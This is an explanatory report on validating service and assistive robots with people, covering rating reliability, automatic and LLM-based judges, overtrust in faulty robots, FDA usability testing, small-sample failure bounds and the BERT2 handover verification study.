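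A questionnaire is *reliable* if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, and *valid* if it measures what researchers want to know. Researchers can check reliability by having people rate the same thing twice. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people scored robot movements, including 200 duplicates each. On the first of two questions, each person's repeated scores agreed almost perfectly, and agreement between people was mostly substantial. Both kinds of agreement were generally lower on the second question, possibly because people had different ideas of how the robot should move to reach its goal efficiently.

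Larger groups give less consistent answers. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025), 34 people completed a full set of control questions about videos of robots, with five questions asked twice. The researchers excluded eight people, almost a quarter, because their repeated answers were too inconsistent. With only five repeated questions, though, a couple of careless answers could be enough to exclude someone. These studies concern scores for robot movements, so their figures do not apply to Godspeed or RoSAS.

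### Automatic measures compared with people

Asking people after every software update is slow, so researchers would like to calculate what people would have said. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues collected ratings of 4,402 robot journeys, mostly simulated, and trained a neural network to predict them. On journeys it had not seen in training, they compared its predictions and some common measures with people's scores:

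| Measure | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 0.37 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.12 |
| Collision with a person | −0.39 |
| Largest number of people within 0.4 m | −0.42 |
| Trained network | 0.80 |

The correlation for distance rose to 0.40 when the researchers compared only how the journeys ranked. An extra half metre probably matters a lot when the robot is close and hardly at all when it is across the room, and an ordinary correlation doesn't capture that well. The correlation for time to collision also rose, to 0.31. Time to collision can still detect a late turn in a corridor, but it is a poor measure of a journey as a whole.

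The network also takes account of the robot's task, which a fixed distance limit cannot do. It rates a close pass as more acceptable when the robot is looking for a fire extinguisher than when it is carrying samples of a deadly virus. But the raters watched videos filmed from above and never had a robot coming towards them. The network therefore predicts the opinions of viewers, and they would probably have missed the foot at the blind corner too.

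Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, had 70 people rate animations of 24 real runs. The researchers sorted the runs into two groups by people's ratings, and then again by 11 automatic measures. They compared the groupings on an index where 1 means the groupings are identical and about 0 means they match no better than chance. All 11 measures together scored −0.04. The researchers then tried all 2,047 combinations of the measures. The best scored 0.54 and combined the robot's speed, its distance from people, the time it spent in the two closest zones and a measure of how much it disturbed people's movement.

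With so many combinations and only 24 runs, a combination could easily do well by luck, and only new runs would show whether this one did. No measure captured smoothness well. Even the total amount of turning, which should have reflected smoothness, correlated too weakly with people's ratings to count. The researchers recommend such measures for preliminary screening and still regard surveys as the standard for final validation.

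Disagreement between people also limits how well any automatic judge can do. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked people and AI models multiple-choice questions, such as whether a pedestrian was in the robot's way, about 60 scenes filmed by a robot in crowds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, matched a given person's answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for another person and 64 per cent for a set of simple rules. Always choosing the most popular answer would have scored 74 per cent, the maximum for any judge that gives one answer per question. A score of 62 per cent is therefore less of a failure than it sounds, and newer models may get closer to 74.

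Language models agree with people much better about some things than others. For *H2R-Bench* (2026), a panel of models and three people scored 660 AI-generated videos of robots reproducing human actions. The panel's scores correlated with the people's at 0.79 to 0.88 on four measures of how well the action had carried over to the robot. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) reported correlations of 0.82 and 0.83 between GPT-4 and people in two studies that used written descriptions of robots' behaviour. However, GPT-4 rated the behaviour too favourably, and it correctly described fewer than half of the videos it was shown.

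Comfort seems much harder to judge. Lockwood and colleagues had five models rate conversations between a robot and 25 older adults, using the transcripts and taking the robot's point of view. Depending on the model, the correlation with people's own ratings was 0.46 to 0.72 for enjoyment. For comfort it was −0.44 to −0.67, so the models tended to give the highest comfort ratings to the people who had found the conversation strangest. The models' repeated ratings were very consistent, so their comfort ratings were reliable but not valid.

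Lockwood and colleagues suggest that the models' comfort ratings reflect engagement instead, since someone can talk eagerly to a robot and still find it strange. An error in reversing the scale would produce the same negative correlations, because the researchers calculated comfort by reversing ratings of strangeness. But their live trial also gives some reason to distrust the models, because the four participants rated strangeness at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the model running the robot rated it at 1.25.

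Giving a model pictures of people's reactions may help, but the model can misread those too. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), an expert checked a model's descriptions of people who had looked at a robot and found 65 of 108 accurate. For now, developers can reasonably use models to check whether a robot did its job, but they should ask people whether they felt comfortable.

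### Why acceptance is not evidence of safety

Even a perfect prediction of people's ratings would not show that a robot is safe, because people can misjudge danger and may not see what the robot is about to hit. In the narrow turn in RESONATE, participants gave their highest overall rating, and 4.0 out of 5 for safety, to a controller that failed two of its five runs.

People may also follow a robot that they have good reason to doubt. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people in an ordinary situation, and half of the participants saw it guide badly. Minutes later, the researchers staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and participants could choose whether to follow the robot. All 26 did, including those who had just seen it fail.

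The experiment has several limits, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that Robinette and colleagues raised some of them. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. They were also young university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The result of 26 out of 26 is also compatible with about one person in ten refusing to follow the robot.

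In further tests, people decided not to follow the robot only when it made a mistake during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested something similar without an emergency. Participants met a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes. The robot then asked them to do unusual things, such as pour orange juice into a potted plant. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its mistakes made little difference to whether they did what it asked. The type of request did matter, for example whether they could undo its effects.

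This result is particularly awkward for user validation. A questionnaire would have shown that people had noticed the faults, so a developer might have expected them to be careful. Participants may have complied partly because they trusted the researchers not to let a robot do serious damage. Nursing home residents might well trust the home in the same way.

The later evidence is mixed. In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, Kannan, Yu and colleagues describe a small variation on the experiment, run by students at Carnegie Mellon University. A hidden operator made a robot fetch objects and point to where they belonged, with no mistakes, some mistakes or only mistakes. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. People complied about equally often in each group, but those with the faultier robots hesitated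 more and often looked to the researchers for confirmation, for instance before throwing a full bottle of dish soap in the bin.

On the other side, Kannan and colleagues cite Hancock and colleagues' 2011 analysis of earlier studies, which found that a robot's performance was the biggest influence on trust. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) also describes the findings as divided. Some of the conflict disappears if trust and compliance are separate. Salem's participants thought less of the faulty robot, as Hancock's analysis would predict, but mostly complied with it anyway. The timing of the mistake may also matter, since people in the emergency reacted more to an error in front of them than to one from a few minutes before.

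Testers should record what people do as well as what they think of the robot. They can have the robot give a wrong but harmless instruction, such as pointing to a cupboard when the participant wants the exit, and count how many people follow it. If most do, the developers can't rely on users to catch the robot's errors and will have to prevent those errors in the robot itself.

### When users disagree

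Once testers have ratings from several people, they still have to turn them into a decision. Suppose ten residents try three settings of a corridor robot. Eight walk steadily, and two use walking frames. These ratings out of 5 are invented:

| Setting | Steady walkers | Frame users | Average of all ten | Touched anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | no |
| Cautious | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | no |
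| Early swerve | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | brushed one frame |

The brisk setting has the highest *average*. An average counts every resident equally, and one careless answer has little effect on it, so it is a sensible choice when the worst outcome is mild annoyance, such as at a robot's humming. But here the scores of eight contented people outweigh those of two who dislike how the robot passes them. The result also depends on who took part. With five frame users and five steady walkers, the brisk setting would average 3.25, the same as the cautious setting and below the early swerve's 3.7.

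Judging each setting by the *worst-off group* favours the early swerve. The argument for this rule is strongest when that group can't avoid the robot and has the most to lose. A steady walker can step round a brisk robot, but someone using a walking frame may fall. However, the score of a group of two depends heavily on one person's mood that day. If testers divide residents into enough small groups, one will probably score badly by chance, so they should choose the groups before they look at the ratings. The rule can also make many people worse off for a tiny gain to a few.

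A *limit that nobody may be made to cross* rules out the early swerve, because it touched someone's frame. No number of satisfied residents should make up for knocking one over, or for entering a bedroom after its occupant has refused. A limit on contact would also rule out a robot that drives onto someone's foot, which an average can hide. But limits work only if they are few and clear. If any resident could veto the robot for any reason, no robot would pass. Two limits can also conflict, as the rules about falls and fires did for the home robot. Somebody has to choose the limits, and the residents should have a say.

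The three approaches work well in sequence. Developers can first reject any setting that crosses a limit, then reject those that leave some group badly off, and use the average to choose among the rest. In this example, they would fix the early swerve so that it no longer touches anyone and test it again, because both groups liked it reasonably well. If it can't be fixed, the cautious setting is the better choice, unless the home regards 2.0 from its frame users as good enough.

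The ratings don't always need to be combined. A robot that recognises residents can knock and enter one resident's room but wait at another's door. This doesn't work in a shared corridor, where a robot that moves briskly to suit one person also moves briskly around everyone else.

Developers can also remove disagreement by accident. Besides the eight inconsistent raters, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues excluded six whose scores were too far from the average. That is defensible when training a network to predict typical judgements, because some of the six may have misunderstood the task. But in a nursing home, the person whose ratings differ most from the others' may be the one who is afraid of the robot, and testers should talk to that person before deleting the data.

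## Trials with real people

Developers learn little from ratings and measurements if the wrong people took part or nobody tried the difficult tasks. Makers of medical devices have the most developed method for avoiding these problems, because a nurse or patient who misunderstands a machine can cause serious harm even when the machine works perfectly. Developers of non-medical robots, such as those that deliver laundry, can use most of this method.

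The main American text is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, but the agency's expectations for validation tests did not fundamentally change, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), an article by the consultancy Emergo by UL. The international counterpart is IEC 62366-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC (2020) combines the 2015 edition with an amendment, and the IEC plans to leave this text unchanged until 2028.

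### Improving a design and testing the finished one

*Formative* trials look for weaknesses while developers can still change the design. A *summative* trial, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, checks whether people can safely use the finished product.

In a formative trial, researchers can interrupt, ask participants to think aloud and change the robot between sessions. Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden operator controls the robot, are formative trials. For example, if three nursing-home residents can't tell whether a robot guiding them to therapy has paused for them or broken down, the developers can add a light that afternoon and try again with the next resident.

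In the final test, participants use the version and instructions that customers will get, and researchers leave them alone as far as possible. FDA does not accept thinking aloud at this stage because people don't normally do it. If developers change the robot after a serious problem, they have to test the changed parts again. FDA also rejects promises to fix a dangerous flaw in the next version, or to add training or a clearer manual, unless the maker has data showing that the remedy works. Without this strict rule, a company could respond to almost any failure by just adding to the manual.

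### Choosing tasks and people

The FDA calls a task *critical* if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, including worse medical care. Manufacturers identify these tasks by how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is, because it is very hard to know how often people will make a mistake before anyone has watched them do the task.

IEC uses the term *hazard-related use scenario* for a way of using the device that could lead to harm. FDA wants the final test to include every critical task, whereas IEC lets makers test either all the hazard-related scenarios or a selection based on the severity of the harm and, optionally, other circumstances of the device. Emergo by UL points out that makers must also define correct use for each scenario they test.

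These definitions don't fully fit an autonomous robot. The FDA defines a "user" as someone who operates or handles the device, so a resident who meets the robot in a corridor doesn't count. The IEC's scenarios exclude device failures unless a user's error caused them. But a robot can knock someone over without anyone making an error, so its developers also need to test how it behaves around bystanders and what happens when it makes a mistake.

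The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or have characteristics that would affect how they interact with the device. For the guide robot, residents who walk steadily, residents with walking frames and caregivers would make three groups, or at least 45 people. If residents with dementia form a fourth group, the minimum is 60. The maker's employees should not take part, except in rare cases where only they will use the device.

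Participants should get the same training, if any, as real users. Some time should pass between training and the test, because people forget. The FDA considers an hour enough in some cases and a day or more necessary in others. Even a day may be too short if a caregiver might first need the emergency stop two months after watching a demonstration.

The test setting has to reproduce the conditions that affect use, such as dim light, noise and interruptions. The FDA doubts that testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room would show how people use it at home. In such cases it recommends testing the device in actual use, but only after simulated use has shown that the device is reasonably safe.

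An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) considers what protection participants need and how researchers will get their informed consent. For the guide robot, a helper might walk behind the resident while a researcher holds a stop button. These precautions can change the result. A dizzy resident may grab the helper, so the researchers would not learn whether she would have leaned on the robot.

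### What counts as a failure

Testers should define success for each task before the trial. For a dizzy resident, they might require the robot to stop within a second, stay still while she leans on it and set off only when she is ready. Otherwise, a developer who sees the robot creep forward by 10 centimetres may decide afterwards that this is acceptable.

Observers look for *use errors*, actions or omissions that the maker did not expect and that caused or could have caused harm. They also record *close calls*, in which someone recovers in time. For example, a resident might avoid a fall by grabbing the handrail when the robot sets off too early. Researchers interview participants afterwards, because some people don't notice their own errors and others make none but can point out what nearly confused them.

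The main purpose of these trials is to find the cause of each error. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion tube while it is still connected to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

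Redesign doesn't always help. FDA also imagines people who skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They have read the warning but say "that's just not how I do it". Redesigning the meter probably wouldn't change this, and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection, so FDA would accept the remaining risk.

Participants sometimes make errors because they know they are in a test. They may fail to check an expiry date because they don't expect researchers to give them expired parts. Similarly, someone may step in front of a robot because they assume the researchers have made it safe. The FDA accepts such explanations, but warns that many of them in one trial suggest the conditions were too unrealistic.

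The FDA sets no overall pass mark. One serious error that a better design could prevent is a reason to change the device, even if everyone else succeeded. A high success rate can therefore distract from a more important failure. Wandercraft (2025) announced a median success rate of 100 per cent on 16 critical tasks with its personal exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. This means that at least half of the scores were perfect, but the others could have been much lower. The success rate for emergency extraction was 80 per cent. Those failures deserve more attention than the median, because getting someone out in an emergency is probably the task where failure matters most.

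### An exoskeleton on the stairs

A fuller public example is the ReWalk P6.0, an exoskeleton that people with spinal cord injuries use with crutches. When the FDA allowed the device's maker to add stair climbing, it published a summary by the maker (FDA, 2023). In the validation trial, 11 patients and 11 companions used a working device in realistic surroundings and answered questions about safety. They completed the tasks without observed difficulty 99 per cent of the time, and nobody reported an injury or other adverse event.

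Both groups were smaller than the recommended 15, though the guidance is not binding and the company cites significant constraints because of who the users are. The summary doesn't identify the tasks behind the remaining 1 per cent, although FDA's method treats them as more important than the other 99 per cent.

The company also surveyed users in Europe, where it has sold the device with the stair function since 2015. Of the 85 respondents, 47 had used it on stairs, and they had climbed or descended 18,038 stairs in total. This comes to 383 stairs each over an average of 26 months, or about 15 a month, which is less than one floor at the company's figure of 17 stairs per floor. One person accounted for 13 per cent of all the stairs.

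The company recorded three adverse events on stairs among all its European users. It attributed them to choosing the wrong mode, not following the instructions and a short handle at the top step, and concluded that the device was not to blame. But choosing the wrong mode may be a use error in FDA's sense, which raises the question of whether the controls made that mistake easy. The company may have investigated this, but the summary gives only its conclusion.

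### What sixty clean trials show

Suppose a robot completes 60 trials without a failure. Its failure rate could be zero, but a robot that sometimes fails could also have been lucky. If it fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

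(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 60 trials the bound is 3/60, or 5 per cent. A perfect record is therefore still just about compatible with a robot that fails, on average, once in 20 trials. If one of the 60 trials had failed, the bound would be nearly 8 per cent.

The rule slightly overestimates the possible failure rate when there are few trials, so exact figures are better there. After 15 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. Based on the 11 ReWalk patients, up to 24 per cent of such patients could have had an adverse event in a similar session.

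Two trials are *independent* if the result of one doesn't help testers predict the result of the other. Trials with the same person rarely are. Suppose a robot always fails with one person in ten, perhaps because they walk too slowly for its sensors, and never with anyone else. If 60 people try it once each, the chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is 99.8 per cent. If six people try it ten times each, the chance is only 47 per cent, because each person gets the same result every time.

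Testers can allow for this by estimating how many independent trials their data are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of trials per person, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 if they are always the same. These are the approximate bounds for ten clean trials by each of six people:

| Similarity within a person (ρ) | Effective number of trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
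|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

Trials without failures can't show which row applies, because everyone's results look the same, whatever the reason. Testers have to choose a value from earlier studies or assume an unfavorable one.

Repeating trials with the same person is still useful because it can reveal intermittent failures linked to the robot's sensors and show whether people learn, tire or become careless. Trials with sixty different people may not be independent either if everyone meets the same robot in the same corridor on a sunny afternoon.

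The same problem affects the ReWalk survey. If none of the 47 people had had an accident, treating every stair as independent would put the accident rate below one in 6,000 stairs. But up to 6 per cent of users could still have an accident over a similar period.

### Finding problems and estimating rare harm

FDA describes validation testing as mainly qualitative. It chose 15 people as a practical minimum for finding most of the problems in a design, not for estimating a failure rate, which these calculations suggest would take far more. It relies partly on a 2003 study in which Faulkner had 60 people use a piece of software and then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of five found 86 per cent of the known problems on average, but one found only 55 per cent. Samples of 15 found 97 per cent on average and never less than 90.

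Those percentages cover only known problems, so a fault that none of the 60 people encountered doesn't count as missed. The study also gave every problem equal weight, and the 3 per cent that were missed could include a dangerous one. The FDA cautions that the chance of encountering a problem varies greatly between people.

If each participant has the same chance of encountering a problem, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

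| People who would encounter the problem | 5 participants | 15 participants | 60 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 67% | 96% | almost certain |
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 54% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 14% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6% |

Small groups are good at finding problems such as a confusing button. Several formative trials with five people each, with a redesign after each trial, may well improve a robot more than one trial with 15. But a small group will almost certainly miss a fall that would happen to one user in a thousand. To show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 independent uses without that failure, which would take 150 days at 20 a day.

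Clinical studies are usually larger, but often still too small to rule out uncommon harms. FDA's *510(k) Summary* (2025) for the Atalante X, an exoskeleton for rehabilitation centres, describes three studies that its maker added to support its use by new groups of patients. The studies included 51 patients and found no serious adverse events, but with so few patients, such events could still affect nearly 6 per cent of users.

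### Weeks and months of use

A short trial can show that people can use a robot, but not whether they will keep using it. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* reports a randomised trial with 161 veterans. For four months, one group had an exoskeleton at home in addition to a wheelchair, and the other had only a wheelchair. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in self-reported mental or physical health.

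The veterans with an exoskeleton used it little. To increase use, the paper recommends changing the device so that people can use it safely with less help from a companion. Researchers could easily miss this obstacle in a laboratory, where someone is always available to help, whereas at home a walk depends on whether a trained relative is free.

*Effect of an exosuit on daily life gait performance* (2026) describes a smaller trial of the Myosuit, a lightweight powered suit for people who can still walk to some extent after a spinal cord injury. Half of the 34 participants had five training sessions, then used the suit at home for six weeks. The others had four conventional sessions and went home without a suit. Activity monitors recorded how long people walked each day before the home period and in its first, third and sixth weeks.

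The estimated difference between the groups was nine minutes a day, with a standard error of eight, so the true difference could plausibly be zero or as much as 25 minutes. The trial was too small to settle whether the suit helps, but its design has advantages over a questionnaire at the end. The monitors' readings don't depend on people's memory or their wish to please the researchers, and measuring in several weeks can reveal a change that an average would hide.

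People often use a robot more when it is new. Kian and colleagues, whose tabletop robot guides therapy exercises, note that long trials have to account for changes in engagement as the novelty wears off. They tested the robot in single laboratory sessions with 103 people and then in four people's homes for six weeks. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the average was 79 in the laboratory and 87.5 at home.

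This doesn't show that people came to like the robot more, because four participants are very few and people who agree to live with a robot for six weeks may have been keener from the start. Participants in both settings wanted better speech input and better coordination between the robot and its website, so the laboratory sessions had already revealed some of the main problems that came up in the home.

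Use may fall because the novelty has worn off, the robot has broken down, or the person has learned the exercises and no longer needs it. Researchers should therefore log every breakdown and every time they had to help, and ask people why they stopped. If a robot works for six weeks because an engineer restarts it remotely every night, the trial does not show how it would work for a customer without that help.

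Results can also look better when dissatisfied people leave a trial. Suppose six residents rate a robot 4.5 out of 5 and four rate it 2, for an average of 3.5. If those four return their robots after a week, the average rises to 4.5 although nobody has changed their mind. The Atalante X summary supports its studies with data from 978 patients who had completed at least three sessions. This leaves out anyone who gave up after the first or second session, perhaps because of pain.

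### Volunteers, stand-ins and videos

Volunteers in a trial may differ from the intended users. In *Battlefield exoskeleton usability for lower-limb trauma in prolonged field care*, a study of a device for soldiers with leg injuries, researchers began with able-bodied adults aged 18 to 40 and excluded anyone with a leg injury.

Starting with healthy people is sensible because they can catch themselves if the device gives way, but they can't tell researchers how much the straps hurt a broken leg.

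The choice of participants also depends on who counts as the user. For a usability study of the Atalante exoskeleton, Shirley Ryan AbilityLab recruited therapists and other rehabilitation staff, trained them over three days and then had them perform simulated tasks. Staff are a sensible choice because they operate the device, but the patients who wear it may have a very different opinion of it.

People may also act differently if they only watch a video. Kian and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded more socially to a robot in the room than to the same robot on a screen, and did what it asked more readily. A video trial could therefore underestimate how many people would follow a wrong instruction.

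### Situations too dangerous to stage

The people most at risk from a robot are often those whom researchers can least justify endangering. Nobody should make a frail care home resident lose her balance to test whether a robot catches her. But excluding frail residents from every trial would also be a mistake, because they would then first meet the robot after the home had bought it, possibly with no researcher watching.

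Researchers can use substitutes, but each leaves something out:

| Substitute | What it can test | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted dummy | Forces, stability and stopping | Fear, grabbing and attempts to recover |
| Healthy performer | The robot's response to a realistic movement | Weakness, pain and real surprise |
| Intended user in a harness | Real movement with less risk of injury | Natural caution, and perhaps natural balance |
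| Simulation or virtual reality | Many dangerous variations | Reliable physical contact, and behaviour that nobody modelled |
| Questions about what people would do | Whether they know about a danger | Whether they act on that knowledge |

The FDA recommends asking users questions when a task would be difficult to stage realistically, for example to check that they know not to use a device in an oxygen-rich room. But its disinfectant wipe example shows the weakness of this approach, because the users in it knew about the risk and skipped the wipe anyway.

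A harness makes a trial less realistic if the robot will accompany people without one in ordinary life. The Atalante X, however, must always be used with a system that protects the wearer from falls, so a trial with that system matches its intended use.

Developers can also split a dangerous scenario into parts. To test what happens when a dizzy resident leans on a guide robot, they could first lock its wheels, place a helper on each side and ask residents to rest against it. Sensors would measure how hard and from which direction the residents push. The developers could then use a dummy to apply the same forces to the moving robot, increasing them until the robot slips or tips over.

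This would give them a measured safety margin without putting a resident at risk. But someone who suddenly feels faint could push faster and harder than someone who has been asked to lean, so the developers would need a generous margin, and the home should report any near-fall once residents start using the robot.

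## Combining proof, simulation and user trials: a robot that hands over objects

Each way of checking a robot has a weakness. Developers can run only a few trials with people, simulations are only as realistic as the program behind them, and the models used in model checking leave out almost everything physical. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied all three methods to one robot and compared the results, which they call *corroborative verification and validation*. When two methods give different results, developers look for a mistake in the model of the robot, the wording of the requirement or the software tools, then correct it and compare again.

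### The robot and its requirements

The robot is BERT2, the humanoid torso that Araiza-Illan and colleagues had tested in simulation. Its three checks before it lets go of an object work like this:

- **Gaze:** motion-tracking cameras measure the position and angle of the person's head, which gives a rough idea of whether they are looking at the object.
- **Pressure:** the robot senses small shifts in its own fingers, which suggest that someone is pulling.
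- **Location:** the cameras check that the person's hand is on the object.

If the checks don't all succeed within a time limit, the robot should keep the object. In the trials, an operator listened for the person to say they were ready and pressed a key to tell the robot, so the results don't include speech recognition errors.

The main requirement is a minimum success rate for handovers. Webster and colleagues set it at 95 per cent for a hypothetical factory and 60 per cent for a research laboratory, based on their own estimates of what would be acceptable. Seven further requirements cover matters such as speed and what the robot does if the person isn't ready.

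### From 100 per cent to 88

The researchers estimated the success rate five times:

| Method | Handovers that succeed |
|---|---|
| Model checking with guessed sensor errors | 99.9995% |
| 100 simulations | 80% |
| 100 trials with ten people | 88% |
| 500 simulations after tuning | 87.8% |
| Model checking after revision | 88.0% |

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability that a model reaches a given outcome, taking every possible path into account. The researchers wrote their model in about 300 lines of code for PRISM, a program that does this. The model covered the person, the three sensors, the robot's decisions and a clock. The person never got distracted and always looked, held and pulled correctly. The researchers had no measurements of the sensors yet, so they guessed that each was right 95 per cent of the time.

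The result was almost 100 per cent because the robot in the model could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds. If the errors are independent, all three sensors are right in about 86 per cent of attempts (0.95³), so the chance of six failed attempts in a row is less than one in 100,000.

In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot sometimes dropped the object, a possibility nobody had considered. The monitor that checked each run would not have detected the drops, because it started checking only after all three sensors had given the right reading. The researchers rewrote it to start when the robot grasped the object.

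The real robot then picked up and carried the object 100 times, dropping it three times. The simulator had overestimated the problem, partly because it used default values for properties such as the object's material.

Next, ten people each did ten handovers, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Videos and sensor records showed why the other 12 failed. In seven, the person pulled too gently for the robot to detect. In three, the cameras briefly lost track of the object and registered it in the wrong place. In the other two, the robot dropped the object.

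The researchers used these findings to tune the simulator. They gave the robot and object more realistic physical properties and made the simulated cameras misplace the object in 3.1 per cent of readings. They also lowered the weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1, roughly the force needed to hold up 100 grams. They chose 1 newton by trial and error, to bring the simulated failure rate close to the one in the trials. In 500 new simulations, 439 handovers succeeded.

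Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model made almost no difference, and it still gave 99.9995 per cent. The trials had measured errors per handover, but the model applied them to each reading and let the robot try again. This is unrealistic for gentle pulling, because someone who pulls too gently now will probably still be doing so a tenth of a second later. The researchers therefore allowed each sensor only one result per handover, and the success rate fell to 90.0 per cent. Adding dropped objects brought it to 88.2, and adding a software crash brought it to 88.0. Anyone can reproduce the final figure by multiplying four success rates:

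0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

These are the shares of handovers in which the robot detects the pull, the cameras locate the object correctly, the grip holds and the software keeps running.

The crash happened once in the 500 tuned simulations, when the robot's control code could not connect to the program that plans its movements and had no instructions for handling the failure. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the crash may never happen on the real robot, for example because the simulation put a different load on the computer. But if it does happen once in 500 handovers, 100 trials have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it. The rate is also very uncertain, because one crash in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

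### What the agreement is worth

Webster and colleagues average the last three results and report a success rate of 87.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.1. That margin measures only how close the three figures are to each other, not how close they are to the robot's true success rate.

The figures are close because the researchers used the trials to adjust the other two methods. Three of the four numbers in the multiplication come directly from the 100 trials, so the product had to be near 88 per cent. The simulator's result could have differed a little more, but the researchers had adjusted the simulator to produce roughly the same failures. The match is also partly luck, since even a perfect simulator would typically differ from the trials by two or three percentage points with this many runs.

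Only the first two predictions were independent, and both were wrong. The simulator's 80 per cent was fairly close to 88, but the simulation got the causes of failure wrong. The simulated robot dropped far too many objects and had none of the sensor errors that caused most of the failures with real people.

A better test would tune the models on some participants and predict the results of others. The first five people succeeded in 86 per cent of their handovers and the last five in 90 per cent, so using the first group's rate to predict the second's would have been out by four points. Predicting results under new conditions, such as a heavier object or people with no training, would be more informative. Other researchers could start with the recordings in the public dataset *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human-Robot Teams* (Western, Araiza-Illan and colleagues,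 2019).

### How sure we can be about 88 per cent

If the 100 trials were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 80 to 93 per cent, well above the laboratory threshold and just below the factory one.

But each person took part ten times, and some did much better than others. Their scores out of ten were 9, 10, 8, 7, 9, 10, 10, 6, 9 and 10. One person accounted for a third of all the failures, and four people had none. The scores vary nearly twice as much as we would expect from chance alone, although with ten people this could still be luck.

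The formula for the effective number of trials can allow for these differences. The scores give an estimate of about 0.09 for ρ, the similarity between one person's results:

100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.09) ≈ 55

With 55 effective trials, the interval widens to about 77 to 94 per cent. But ten people are too few to estimate ρ well, and a simpler calculation that treats each person's score as a single observation gives 78 to 98 per cent. So the robot clearly meets the 60 per cent threshold with people like these. Webster and colleagues conclude that it misses the 95 per cent threshold, which is probably right but not certain, because the second interval includes 95 per cent.

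The participants' backgrounds seriously limit how widely the results apply. Eight of the ten had experience with robots: four were postdoctoral roboticists, three were robotics students and one ran a robotics business. The two newcomers succeeded in 16 of 20 handovers, compared with 72 of 80 for the others. The researchers found no significant effect of experience, but with only two newcomers, the trial was very unlikely to detect one. A postdoctoral roboticist had the lowest score, so experience doesn't explain all the differences between participants.

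Everyone received instructions and then practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. The 88 per cent excludes these practice runs, of which there were 48. Thirty of them were the three successes that ended each person's practice, so at most 18 runs failed. Seven people needed more than three runs, so at least seven runs failed. The success rate during practice was therefore between 63 and 85 per cent. For an untrained hospital visitor, that range is probably a better guide than 88 per cent, and it may still be too optimistic.

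### A person who isn't ready

The researchers worked to bring the three methods into agreement only on the success rate. They checked the other seven requirements without trying to resolve the differences. The table gives the calculated probability for the formal model and, for the other two methods, the number of passes out of the runs that tested each requirement.

| Requirement | Formal model | Simulation | Trials |
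|---|---|---|---|
| If the person isn't ready, keep the object | 100% | 53 of 53 | never tested |
| If the person is ready, hand it over | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Decide within a time limit | 100% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Start at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
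| Move the hand at less than 250 mm per second within 10 cm of the person | not modelled | never tested | 90 of 90 |

The top row matters most for safety, because a robot that lets go too soon could drop something heavy or sharp on someone's foot. None of the three methods really tested for this, though the results look reassuring.

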